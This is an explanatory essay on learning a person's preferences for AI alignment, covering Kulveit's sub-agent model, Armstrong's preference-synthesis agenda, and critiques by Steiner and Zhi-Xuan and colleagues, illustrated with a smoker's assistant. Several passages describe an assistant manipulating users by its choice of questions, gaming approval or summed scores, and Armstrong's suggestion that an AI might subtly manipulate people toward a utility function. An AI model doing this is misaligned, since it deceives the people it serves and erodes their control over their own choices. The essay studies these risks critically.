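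We normally tell beliefs and desires apart by what should change when they don't match the world. A person should revise a mismatched belief, whereas a desire leads her to try to change the world. When Daniel Filan raised this in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit answered that in active inference some predictions are fixed. The brain can't get used to a falling body temperature by predicting a lower one, so the person has to warm up. Over time she also learns to expect to be wearing a sweater when it's 10 degrees outside, and this expectation works as a goal because it leads her to pick up the sweater on her way out.

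In Kulveit's model, the mind contains many subprograms that each track a variable, such as hunger or social status, and prompt action when it falls short of its predicted level. He calls them sub-agents because he thinks each acts somewhat like an agent with its own utility function. Some may also model the others and compete with them.

If he is right, the usual plan of inferring what someone wants from what she believes and does may not work. Kulveit describes a person whose brain strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who then acts in ways that bring them about. If she turns up late to a job interview, an observer might say that she wants to fail, or that she expects to fail and has given up. In this model, the same prediction is both her expectation and her goal. Looking inside Alice's head helped with the poker game because her beliefs about the cards were separate from her aims,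 but here there might be no separate aim to find.

The theory of the brain is the weakest part of this account. Kulveit has no formal training in neuroscience. He put the odds at 95% for predictive processing as a theory of perception, 60% for active inference as a basic design of the mind, and 80% for these theories fitting together with a mind made of several agents. A commenter objected that some versions of active inference behave exactly like an ordinary utility maximiser, so the theory by itself predicts nothing special about human conflict. The commenter added that a brain built to avoid surprises should avoid novelty, while people often seek it. But Kulveit's argument about conflicting parts doesn't depend on how the brain implements them, as the same commenter accepted.

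### How several parts can fail to act as one

A person can lack a good utility function even if each of their parts has one. Kulveit's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Suppose a woman has an evening free. One part of her tracks an unfinished report and another tracks how tired she is, and each can press its case or hold back. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to the two parts.

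| What the parts do | The evening | Worth to the work part | Worth to the rest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | An hour's work, then an early night | 3 | 3 |
| Only work presses | She works until midnight | 4 | 0 |
| Only rest presses | She goes to bed and writes nothing | 0 | 4 |
| Both press | She half works and half watches videos until one | 1 | 1 |

Each part gets more by pressing, whatever the other part does, so she ends up with the videos. Both parts would be better off with an hour's work and an early night, but an observer who sees her watch videos every night will conclude that she prefers the videos. No weighting of the parts' utilities could rank the videos higher, so a utility function that fits her behaviour ranks the two options wrongly for both parts. If the parts sometimes cooperate and sometimes retaliate, her evenings will also vary from night to night, even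 when her options are the same.

A person whose parts bargain well can still behave unlike a single utility maximiser. A standard rule from the mathematician John Nash picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains. Suppose a Saturday hike is worth 1 to one part and 0 to another, while a visit to friends is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Either plan gives a product of 0, but tossing a coin between them gives each part an expected gain of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. Under this rule, the person therefore prefers the toss to either plan. A single utility maximiser never strictly prefers the toss to both plans, because it values the toss at the average of the two.

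Kulveit expects people to look most like utility maximisers when one part dominates or the parts have found a stable way to trade. This is more likely in a narrow field. He suggests that someone may be very consistent when trading shares for money, but may swap money, free time and friendship at very different rates from one week to the next.

### Questions that choose who answers

If a person's habits, reflexes and goals each have more influence in some situations than in others, a question can change the answer by changing which of them she draws on. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* makes the same point about experiments: different systems drive behaviour at different times, so one person can show different values under different conditions. The smoker's assistant can prompt her to answer from habit by asking "Shall I reorder your usual?", or to plan by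 asking "What would you like to have in the house next month?" Both questions are honest, but an assistant rewarded for each yes could learn to ask the first one whenever it was trying to sell her cigarettes.

Asking people for a considered statement may also bias what they report. Kulveit suspects that the part of the mind that explains our choices in words spends much of its effort following social rules and giving other people acceptable reasons for what we do. An AI that learned only from what people say might pick up their society's norms and miss whatever they don't put into words. Some of a person's preferences may also come from her guesses about what her friends prefer, in which case an AI might learn more by watching the group than by studying her alone.

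Kulveit describes four things it could mean to align an AI with a person like this, or make it do what she wants. They apply to the smoker's assistant as follows.

An assistant that goes by her reactions acts without asking and learns from whether she approves. It observes only the result of her inner conflict, and manipulating her into approving might be easier for a very capable system than helping her. The conflict may also leave her unable to respond, and the assistant would be wrong to take her silence as contentment.

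The assistant can ask her questions and learn from the answers, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person and a machine work together while the machine learns the person's reward function. But its choice of questions gives some parts of her more influence than others. If the parts disagree, the outcome could be close to arbitrary, and the assistant would have a lot of power over it. Kulveit notes that an assistant that only watches her reactions can run into the same problem, since it can act to provoke a reaction from one part.

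A large neural network could learn to predict what a person would want or approve of, including how their habits, reflexes and goals combine to produce a decision. If the network simulated the person in enough detail, it might contain something that could suffer. Developers might also want the model to think for longer or more powerfully than the person can. Some habits, reflexes or goals might then grow stronger faster than others, and even if they all grew at the same rate, conflicts between them might have different outcomes.

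The assistant could aim to do what she wants it to do and work out the details for itself. This is vaguer and leaves much of the problem to the assistant. It might settle on one part of her and find that this part consistently endorses the choice, even though another part would have endorsed being chosen just as consistently. Kulveit also finds it hard to see how anyone could check that a system had this aim.

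The problem with asking people what they prefer has the most evidence, because it doesn't depend on Kulveit's model of the mind. A student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study ranked two bets one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. An assistant could steer him toward the riskier bet just by asking him for prices.

### Dividing utility fairly among the parts

The commenter who questioned active inference thought it would be good news if the mind were made of agents. If each part has a utility function, an AI only has to find a fair way to divide utility among them, which the commenter called "not too hard". Kulveit also hypothesizes that the parts have utility functions, and he adds that they would probably agree on many things, such as not wanting to die a horrible death. The difficulty is in cases where they disagree, such as cigarettes.

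Suppose the smoker has two parts, one for craving and one for health, and the table shows what her options for the evening are worth to each.

| Cigarettes tonight | Worth to craving | Worth to health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Two | 5 | 7 |
| Ten | 10 | 0 |

Adding the columns gives 10 for no cigarettes, 12 for two and 10 for ten, so two looks like a fair compromise. But suppose health is really two parts, one that tracks her breathing and one that tracks whether she will live to see her grandchildren grow up, each with the numbers in the last column. The totals become 20, 19 and 10, and now she should have none. The result therefore depends on how many parts the modeller counts. Neuroscientists usually count three, and Peysakhovich's snack model has two. Kulveit notes that psychologists often describe parts almost as complex as whole people, while the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described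 some as simple as logic gates. Armstrong's procedure avoids counting parts by weighting individual preferences, partly by what the person thinks of them.

The numbers also need a common unit. Craving's preferences are the same whether we write them as 0, 5 and 10 or as 0, 50 and 100, but with the larger numbers the totals for her original two parts are 10, 57 and 100, and ten cigarettes seems to be the fair choice. Nash's product rule solves this problem, because multiplying one part's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten and doesn't change their order. But the rule needs a fallback, meaning what each part gets if they fail to agree. If the fallback is a miserable evening of arguing with herself, worth 2 to each part, two cigarettes is the only option on the list that leaves both parts better off. If the fallback is her current habit of ten cigarettes, any cut makes craving worse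 off, so the rule leaves her smoking ten. If the fallback is no cigarettes, health can block even one. The result therefore depends on the fallback, and her behaviour can't show which fallback is fair.

Fair division also assumes that every part has a utility function over outcomes, which is doubtful for the parts that neuroscientists describe. The commuter's habit assigns a value to buying the newspaper but not to having it, so it gives no value to a subscription or a book of crosswords. The only way to give the habit its share is to keep buying papers she doesn't want. Reflexes fit the assumption even less well. The animals that chased receding food would have got it by walking away from it, so an assistant could satisfy the reflex or feed the animal, but not both. Kulveit's sub-agents do have utility functions, but he thinks these are defined over abstract variables deep inside the brain's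 model of the world. To work out what a cigarette is worth to one of them, an assistant would need that model, including its beliefs.

Even if all this could be settled, a part might not deserve a fair share. The smoker could reasonably say that her craving should get nothing, and her assistant would need a reason to overrule her.

Kulveit later named the general difficulty in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), written with Rose Hadshar. They argued that telling an AI to do what a person wants leaves out how it should treat conflicts within that person, and that the same question arises for companies and countries. His *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) calls for a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. Game theory covers how separate agents interact, but offers much less on how a whole relates to its parts, such as when a company does well by exhausting its employees.

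Without such a theory, developers might be tempted to make a person's preferences consistent and optimise the result. Kulveit asked in 2018 what would happen if someone learned a human's conflicting motivations and then selected them for behaving like a utility maximiser. He thought one part might take control and eliminate the others. The AI would then have a consistent utility function, but the person it was learned from might not recognise it as their own.

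## Armstrong's procedure for merging a person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong also wants one consistent utility function, but he tries to build it without letting one part of the person eliminate the others. He made a first attempt in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. His longer research agenda, published in 2019, describes how an AI could build a utility function out of the many small preferences a person has at about one moment. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that people could make AI safe this way, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would help other methods.

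### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within a small mental model that leaves out most of the world. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone who would rather see a film with a friend than without. Her model contains the film, herself and the friend, and almost anything else could change without affecting her judgement.

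In symbols, J(A, B) is positive if she judges A to be better than B, and its size, or weight, is how strongly she holds that judgment. Swapping the two situations changes only the sign, so J(B, A) = −J(A, B). For most pairs of situations J has no value, because she has never compared them.

Armstrong had helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, so he looks for them in people's mental models. Someone who lies about what she wants usually knows that what she says differs from what she thinks. Armstrong takes the judgement in her mental model as her real preference at that moment. He acknowledges that this is a normative assumption.

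An AI would still have to work out which patterns in the brain stand for "friend" or "cigarette". Armstrong suggests treating each guess as a prediction. If a pattern means hunger, for example, it should show up shortly before the person eats. If it shows up before something else, the guess was wrong.

The procedure also removes some preferences that rest on false beliefs. Suppose a man wants to date someone because he thinks the relationship would make him happy and respected. The AI keeps his wishes for happiness and respect, but steers him away from the relationship if he is wrong about its effects. The procedure does not correct bad values, so if he is selfish or bigoted, his utility function will reflect that.

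### Questions the AI only imagines

People have very few comparisons in mind at once. When the smoker is choosing between two brands, she probably isn't thinking about her lungs. Armstrong therefore also uses one-step hypotheticals, which are brief questions or events that would lead her to make a comparison she isn't making now. For example, someone could ask her, "Would you like to climb the stairs without stopping for breath?" A two-hour lecture on lung disease wouldn't count, because it could change what she wants.

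The AI estimates, without asking her, how she would react to each of these questions if it were the first she heard in a given week, so no answer can affect the next. The questions can be odd, such as what rights she would give a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals, but the AI gives less weight to her reactions when the situation is far from ordinary life.

The earlier experiments on choosing and pricing suggest that asking people about a preference can create it. Armstrong accepts this. When a commenter asked whether the hypotheticals would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, he answered that they would do a bit of both. He expects people's reactions to vary with the wording, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is itself informative.

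An AI that only imagines asking the questions avoids changing the person by asking them, but it still has to decide what to do with a preference that would exist only because of the question. An AI that perfectly predicted the student with the two bets would predict both of his conflicting rankings. If its list happened to contain more questions about prices than about choices, the riskier bet might come out ahead for that reason alone. Armstrong would have the AI group similar preferences, which should reduce this double counting, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

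### Putting preferences on one scale

The AI then turns each group of partial preferences into a general one. For example, a woman's fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become a preference against violence and theft. This preference applies to every situation, but only to the violence and theft in it.

The simplest way to combine general preferences is to add up their weights. Suppose the smoker's craving counts for smoking tonight with a weight of 0.6, and her concern for her health counts against it with a weight of 0.5. The sum is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so her combined preference is to smoke.

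With more than two options, the AI needs to know how good each is by each preference, and the numbers need a common unit. Armstrong's current choice in 2019 was mean-max normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0:

score = (utility − average utility) / (best utility − average utility).

The table applies this to the smoker's evening. It uses the utilities from the earlier example of dividing utility between her parts (0, 5 and 10 for craving; 10, 7 and 0 for health).

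| Cigarettes tonight | Craving score | Health score | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Two | 0 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Ten | 1 | −1.31 | −0.05 |

Two cigarettes wins, and Armstrong expects such compromises to be common because few preferences are exact opposites. The method also solves the problem of units, since the craving's scores are still −1, 0 and 1 if we write its utilities as 0, 50 and 100.

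But the scores depend on which outcomes go into the average. She might also have a fourth option, forty cigarettes, which scores no higher than ten cigarettes on craving and −20 on health. She would never choose it, since ten is at least as good by both preferences. But it lowers the average for health, and on the new scale the difference between two cigarettes and ten is small. The totals become −0.50 for none, 0.16 for two and 0.63 for ten, so the procedure now favours ten. Armstrong averages over all possible outcomes, so he can't leave out the forty. Someone would have to decide how much each outcome counts towards the average. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had looked for a method with all the formal properties one would want and hadn't found one, although he thought several were acceptable.

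Armstrong also treats preferences about identity differently, because he thinks they are easily lost. Wanting humanity to understand black holes is a preference about the world, but wanting to understand them yourself is a preference about who you are. By default, the AI adds up preferences about the world and combines identity preferences with a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score. Suppose a man wants to be both brave and kind. One life scores 10 for bravery and 0 for kindness, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours the first life by 10 to 8, but taking the minimum favours the second by 4 to 0, because the first life has no kindness at all.

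### Preferences about preferences

The smoker also wishes she didn't crave cigarettes. In Armstrong's procedure, this meta-preference lowers the craving's weight before the AI adds up her preferences. If the meta-preference halves the weight, the sum for smoking is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and she shouldn't smoke. With the original three options, the totals become 0.20 for none, 0.15 for two and −0.35 for ten.

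The result depends on how much force the meta-preference has.

| Cut in the craving's weight | New weight | Sum for smoking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| One sixth | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| All of it | 0 | −0.50 |

Armstrong doesn't say how large the cut should be. He says only that a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary one, such as love for a particular person. So the developers would have to choose a rule for converting the strength of a wish into a cut, and in this example whether she smokes depends on whether the cut is more or less than a sixth.

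Meta-preferences can also conflict. Suppose she dislikes worrying so much about her health, and this cuts health's weight by 40%. The sum is then 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which gives the AI no answer. Two meta-preferences may also disagree about the same craving. She might want to be free of addiction, with a weight of 0.5, and to be someone who follows her impulses, with a weight of 0.2. The AI combines these first, as it does ordinary preferences, and gets a net weight of 0.3. If that means a 30% cut, the craving drops to 0.42 and the sum is −0.08, against smoking. If her wish to be impulsive had a weight of 0.4, the cut would be only 10% and the sum would be 0.04, in favour of smoking.

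There can be further levels above these. A philosopher might want meta-preferences to count for more than ordinary preferences, or want her final values to be simple. The AI starts at the top level and works down, using the result at each level to adjust the level below. This order prevents some loops. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple idea, so without the order it could keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong leaves some self-referring preferences unresolved, such as a wish to penalise all simple meta-preferences.

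Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues and Peysakhovich, who take system 2's preferences to be the person's own, Armstrong by default gives a long-term wish to be thin no priority over a wish for cake now. Long-term wishes usually come to count for more because most people have meta-preferences that favour them, but they would not take priority for someone who was content to live for the moment.

### Why construct a utility function

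Armstrong knows that people's preferences don't form a utility function, but he wants to construct one because he expects other kinds of preference to be unstable. Someone with circular preferences, like the stamp collector, will probably notice the circle and stop trading, but where she stops depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong also expects people to gain more control over their own minds and use it to remove such inconsistencies. He would rather choose a consistent result carefully than let people drift into one.

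Armstrong says that the AI constructs this utility function rather than discovering it. In his view, the smoker has only partial preferences, which can be combined in several ways, and no true utility function that the AI could find with enough data. One commenter concluded that once someone has fixed the procedure and the model of the person, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed that this was one reason he talks about synthesis.

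If no answer is uniquely right, it makes little sense to look for the best one. Armstrong aims for an adequate result, one that respects most of what the person wants and avoids disasters. He argues that if a small change to the procedure would lead to a disaster, something has already gone wrong. The smoker example partly meets this standard. With three options and a health weight of 0.5, two cigarettes wins for any craving weight between about 0.35 and 0.81, so the AI could misjudge her craving quite badly without doing much harm. But adding the forty-cigarette option moved the answer from two to ten without any change in her weights, so the choice of scale may be more dangerous than errors in the weights.

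Many philosophers would prefer to let a person reflect until her preferences and meta-preferences agree, which they call reflective equilibrium. Armstrong thinks this could take her too far from her original values. He imagines wanting to be more compassionate and repeatedly changing into the person he would then like to be. He first values insects as much as humans, then rocks, and finally gets rid of humans because they damage mountains, with each version of him approving of the next. He also worries that seeking equilibrium would discard much of what people care about, because very simple values can reach it easily.

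### Steiner's objections

The AI researcher Charlie Steiner sympathised with the project but thought Armstrong had designed too many of its parts by hand. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), he compared this with early work on image recognition. Researchers spent years giving computers rules about edges and shapes, and then did much better with large networks that learned their own rules. The computer scientist Rich Sutton calls this pattern the bitter lesson.

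The Future of Life Institute's interviewer raised the same point with Armstrong. He replied that with image recognition, anyone can check whether the network has found the cat. Nobody has a list of correct utility functions to check against, so more data can't show which of his restrictions are unnecessary. He included these restrictions mainly to avoid disasters, for example by telling the AI not to simplify people's preferences too much.

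This is a good answer to the claim that data could replace the whole design, but Steiner doesn't quite claim that. He argues that a model trained only to predict people would tend to describe them in ever finer physical detail, where their values no longer appear. He wants researchers to first learn how to make an AI describe people in roughly the terms people use themselves, and then design the rest. He compares this to building a dam, which requires understanding water and concrete before drawing the plans.

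Steiner suspects that most of the difficulty is in finding the partial preferences, a step that Armstrong's outline covers fairly briefly. When the smoker says she'd like "just one", the AI has to know whether her mental model contains one cigarette or the evening that usually follows it. To find out, it may already need the general understanding of people that the procedure was supposed to provide. Armstrong partly agrees, since he calls finding these models the most important part of the project. He thinks that neuroscience would help, and that an AI could meanwhile infer some of the models indirectly if it tracked its uncertainty.

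Large language models have since made it more plausible that a machine can learn the terms people think in. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that these models may learn roughly what many value words mean from the way people write. But the general meaning of "healthy" is not enough to tell what one woman has in mind when she lights a cigarette.

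Steiner also objects to the order of the steps. The AI settles the highest meta-preferences first, so they can influence everything below them, and these are the preferences people have thought about least. Steiner says people often propose principles for reasoning about values that would be disastrous if applied. A man may sincerely say that his values should all follow from one simple rule without noticing that the rule gives no weight to his children. Steiner thinks the procedure needs such principles only because it collects people's judgements one question at a time, with no overall model of the person to make them consistent.

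Armstrong's safeguard is that the man's love for his children can outweigh a weakly held principle, but this doesn't help if he holds the principle strongly. When the researcher Wei Dai raised a similar worry, Armstrong said he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences of people with terrible meta-preferences. That seems sensible, but then the designer decides whose meta-preferences are terrible, and how the AI combines a person's preferences no longer depends only on that person's own views.

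### Whether the result is what people care about

Even if an AI could carry out every step, the result might leave out something important. One commenter valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to extend this preference to every possible universe, because he couldn't tell which physical systems have experiences. He didn't see how ordinary machine learning could do it for him. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and said the problem belongs to the earlier step of working out what a person's concepts refer to.

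Armstrong considers gaps like this harder to deal with than contradictions. Most people think slavery is wrong, partly because slaves don't choose it. If someone bred a race of people who strongly wanted to be slaves but didn't enjoy it, our usual reasons would conflict, and most of us have no settled view to extract. He therefore wants the AI to be wary of futures where familiar concepts no longer clearly apply. A future like the one in Star Trek would be fine, since its characters face choices we understand.

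Armstrong's main argument that the result would be safe is that people also have preferences against disasters. Suppose an AI learned that we dislike pain and decided to end all human relationships because they can be painful. Almost everyone would object to a life of total loneliness, and those objections would be in the data too. A clever AI should see this at least as easily as we do, even if it could only approximate the full procedure. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that the full procedure captures what we care about. Armstrong answered that he argues for this in much of his agenda, but that it needs more research. The argument about loneliness covers failures that people can recognise, but gives less protection against the slow loss of something they'd find hard to name.

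People might also reject the result because a machine produced it. Armstrong expects that if an AI told us "this is what you really prefer", almost everyone would say no. If someone doesn't want their values synthesised at all, no synthesis can satisfy that wish. He suggests involving people in the construction so that they're more likely to accept it, and at one point considers letting the AI subtly manipulate them towards a utility function that we are confident is safe. A commenter objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. Manipulation also seems inconsistent with the rest of the procedure, which uses imagined questions to avoid influencing people.

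Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he worried most about this problem and about people's wish to keep improving morally. With a fixed utility function, people can still learn facts and skills, but it isn't obvious that they can come to value something new.

### Values that resist a single scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether an AI should aim at a person's preferences at all. They cite Armstrong's 2019 work as one attempt to find the right utility function for an AI to maximise, and they think such attempts go wrong in several ways.

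Some values may not fit on one scale. Suppose a woman can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country where she'd be secure but have no political freedom. As with the choice between the pyramids and the panda, she may neither prefer one option nor consider them equal, and a utility function can't represent that. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 would be enough to make her stay, but it probably wouldn't be. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can leave a pair unranked because a person's choices conflict, but here she might not have a preference at all.

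The traditional reply is that someone with gaps in her preferences will lose money. She could agree to swap staying for moving, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap moving for staying with $100 less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down, so she'd refuse the second swap. This removes one reason for forcing her preferences into a complete ranking, but Armstrong's complaint about order remains, because where she lives may still depend on which offer came first. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is a fault or just what happens when neither option is better.

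Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are products of something more basic. To say that someone prefers A to B is to say nothing about why, and without the reasons it is hard to predict what she'd want in a new situation. They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages:

1. **Evaluate.** She judges the options by separate values, such as health, pleasure and friendship.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these values against each other as far as the context allows, and may leave some options unranked.
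3. **Decide.** She acts on whatever ranking she has.

The weights the smoker gives her preferences can change with her role. At work, she might put finishing a report ahead of almost everything, but as a parent she might rank it near the bottom. If so, an average of the two sets of weights might not suit her in either role.

Their alternative is to align an AI with standards for its own role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It helps her understand a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, lets her values grow without manipulating them, and won't harm other people for her. It still learns her preferences, but uses them as information about how to help. For the smoker, this might mean asking in the morning how she'd like it to handle requests for cigarettes in the evening, and telling her plainly when it is holding her to her answer.

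Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will usually trade quality against cost or time against comfort. The smoker's order shows that even buying groceries can involve more than these trade-offs.

A defender of synthesis could say that Armstrong's utility function is more flexible than this criticism suggests. It can depend on context and history, so it can rank the same options differently at work and at home. Armstrong points out that it can also represent strict rules, by giving 1 to obeying them all and 0 to breaking any. Partial preferences come from mental models that contain some of the person's reasons, so they are more than rankings. Someone who wants "natural" food may be thinking of health, tradition and clean rivers, and Armstrong would have the AI use these associations when the word itself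 no longer helps.

Flexibility is risky too, because an assistant that adds up its scores across contexts gains by steering the person into contexts where high scores are easy. The smoker is easier to please on evenings with friends who smoke, so an assistant that maximised the total might encourage more such evenings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving an AI a complete ranking within each sequence of contexts but none between sequences, so that it has no reason to prefer one sequence to another. They admit that it's unclear how to build this at scale. Armstrong's defender would instead rely on the smoker's wish not to be manipulated, which would have to outweigh everything the assistant could gain.

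The defender can also ask how a good assistant should act when the smoker asks for one thing in the morning and another at night. Respecting her values requires a view about which request expresses them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, but they don't say when, and they expect society to settle the standards collectively. So their approach needs normative assumptions too, but these are about how an assistant should behave, and people can discuss and revise them without first agreeing on what the smoker really wants. An assistant can also leave a hard choice to her, which an AI that maximises a utility function would do only if that function valued her choosing for herself.

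### From sketch to working system

Armstrong numbered his agenda 0.9 because he didn't consider it finished. He wanted others to make it rigorous, turn it into code and test it, starting in simple artificial environments. He published a toy model of the procedure and invited people to make its ideas work more generally.

Armstrong's later work addresses what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, which he calls "model splintering" in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Physicists once explained light as waves in a substance called the ether. When they gave up the ether, they found a new framework that could accommodate their earlier results. An AI would need to do something similar with a goal such as protecting what is "natural".

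Developers already use methods that resemble the weighting step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe systems that learn a separate reward model for each of several values and add up the scores with weights that depend on the context. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested feed sliders that let users set the weights on 19 values. But these systems get their numbers from ratings or settings, and they don't look for preferences in anyone's mental models or let one level of preference adjust the next.

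Armstrong only sketched those steps in his 2019 agenda. He described what a partial preference is and how researchers might recognise one in a brain, but gave no working method for collecting the huge number the procedure needs. He also left open how to predict people's reactions to questions they never hear, and how much a person's wish not to want a cigarette should count against their desire for one.
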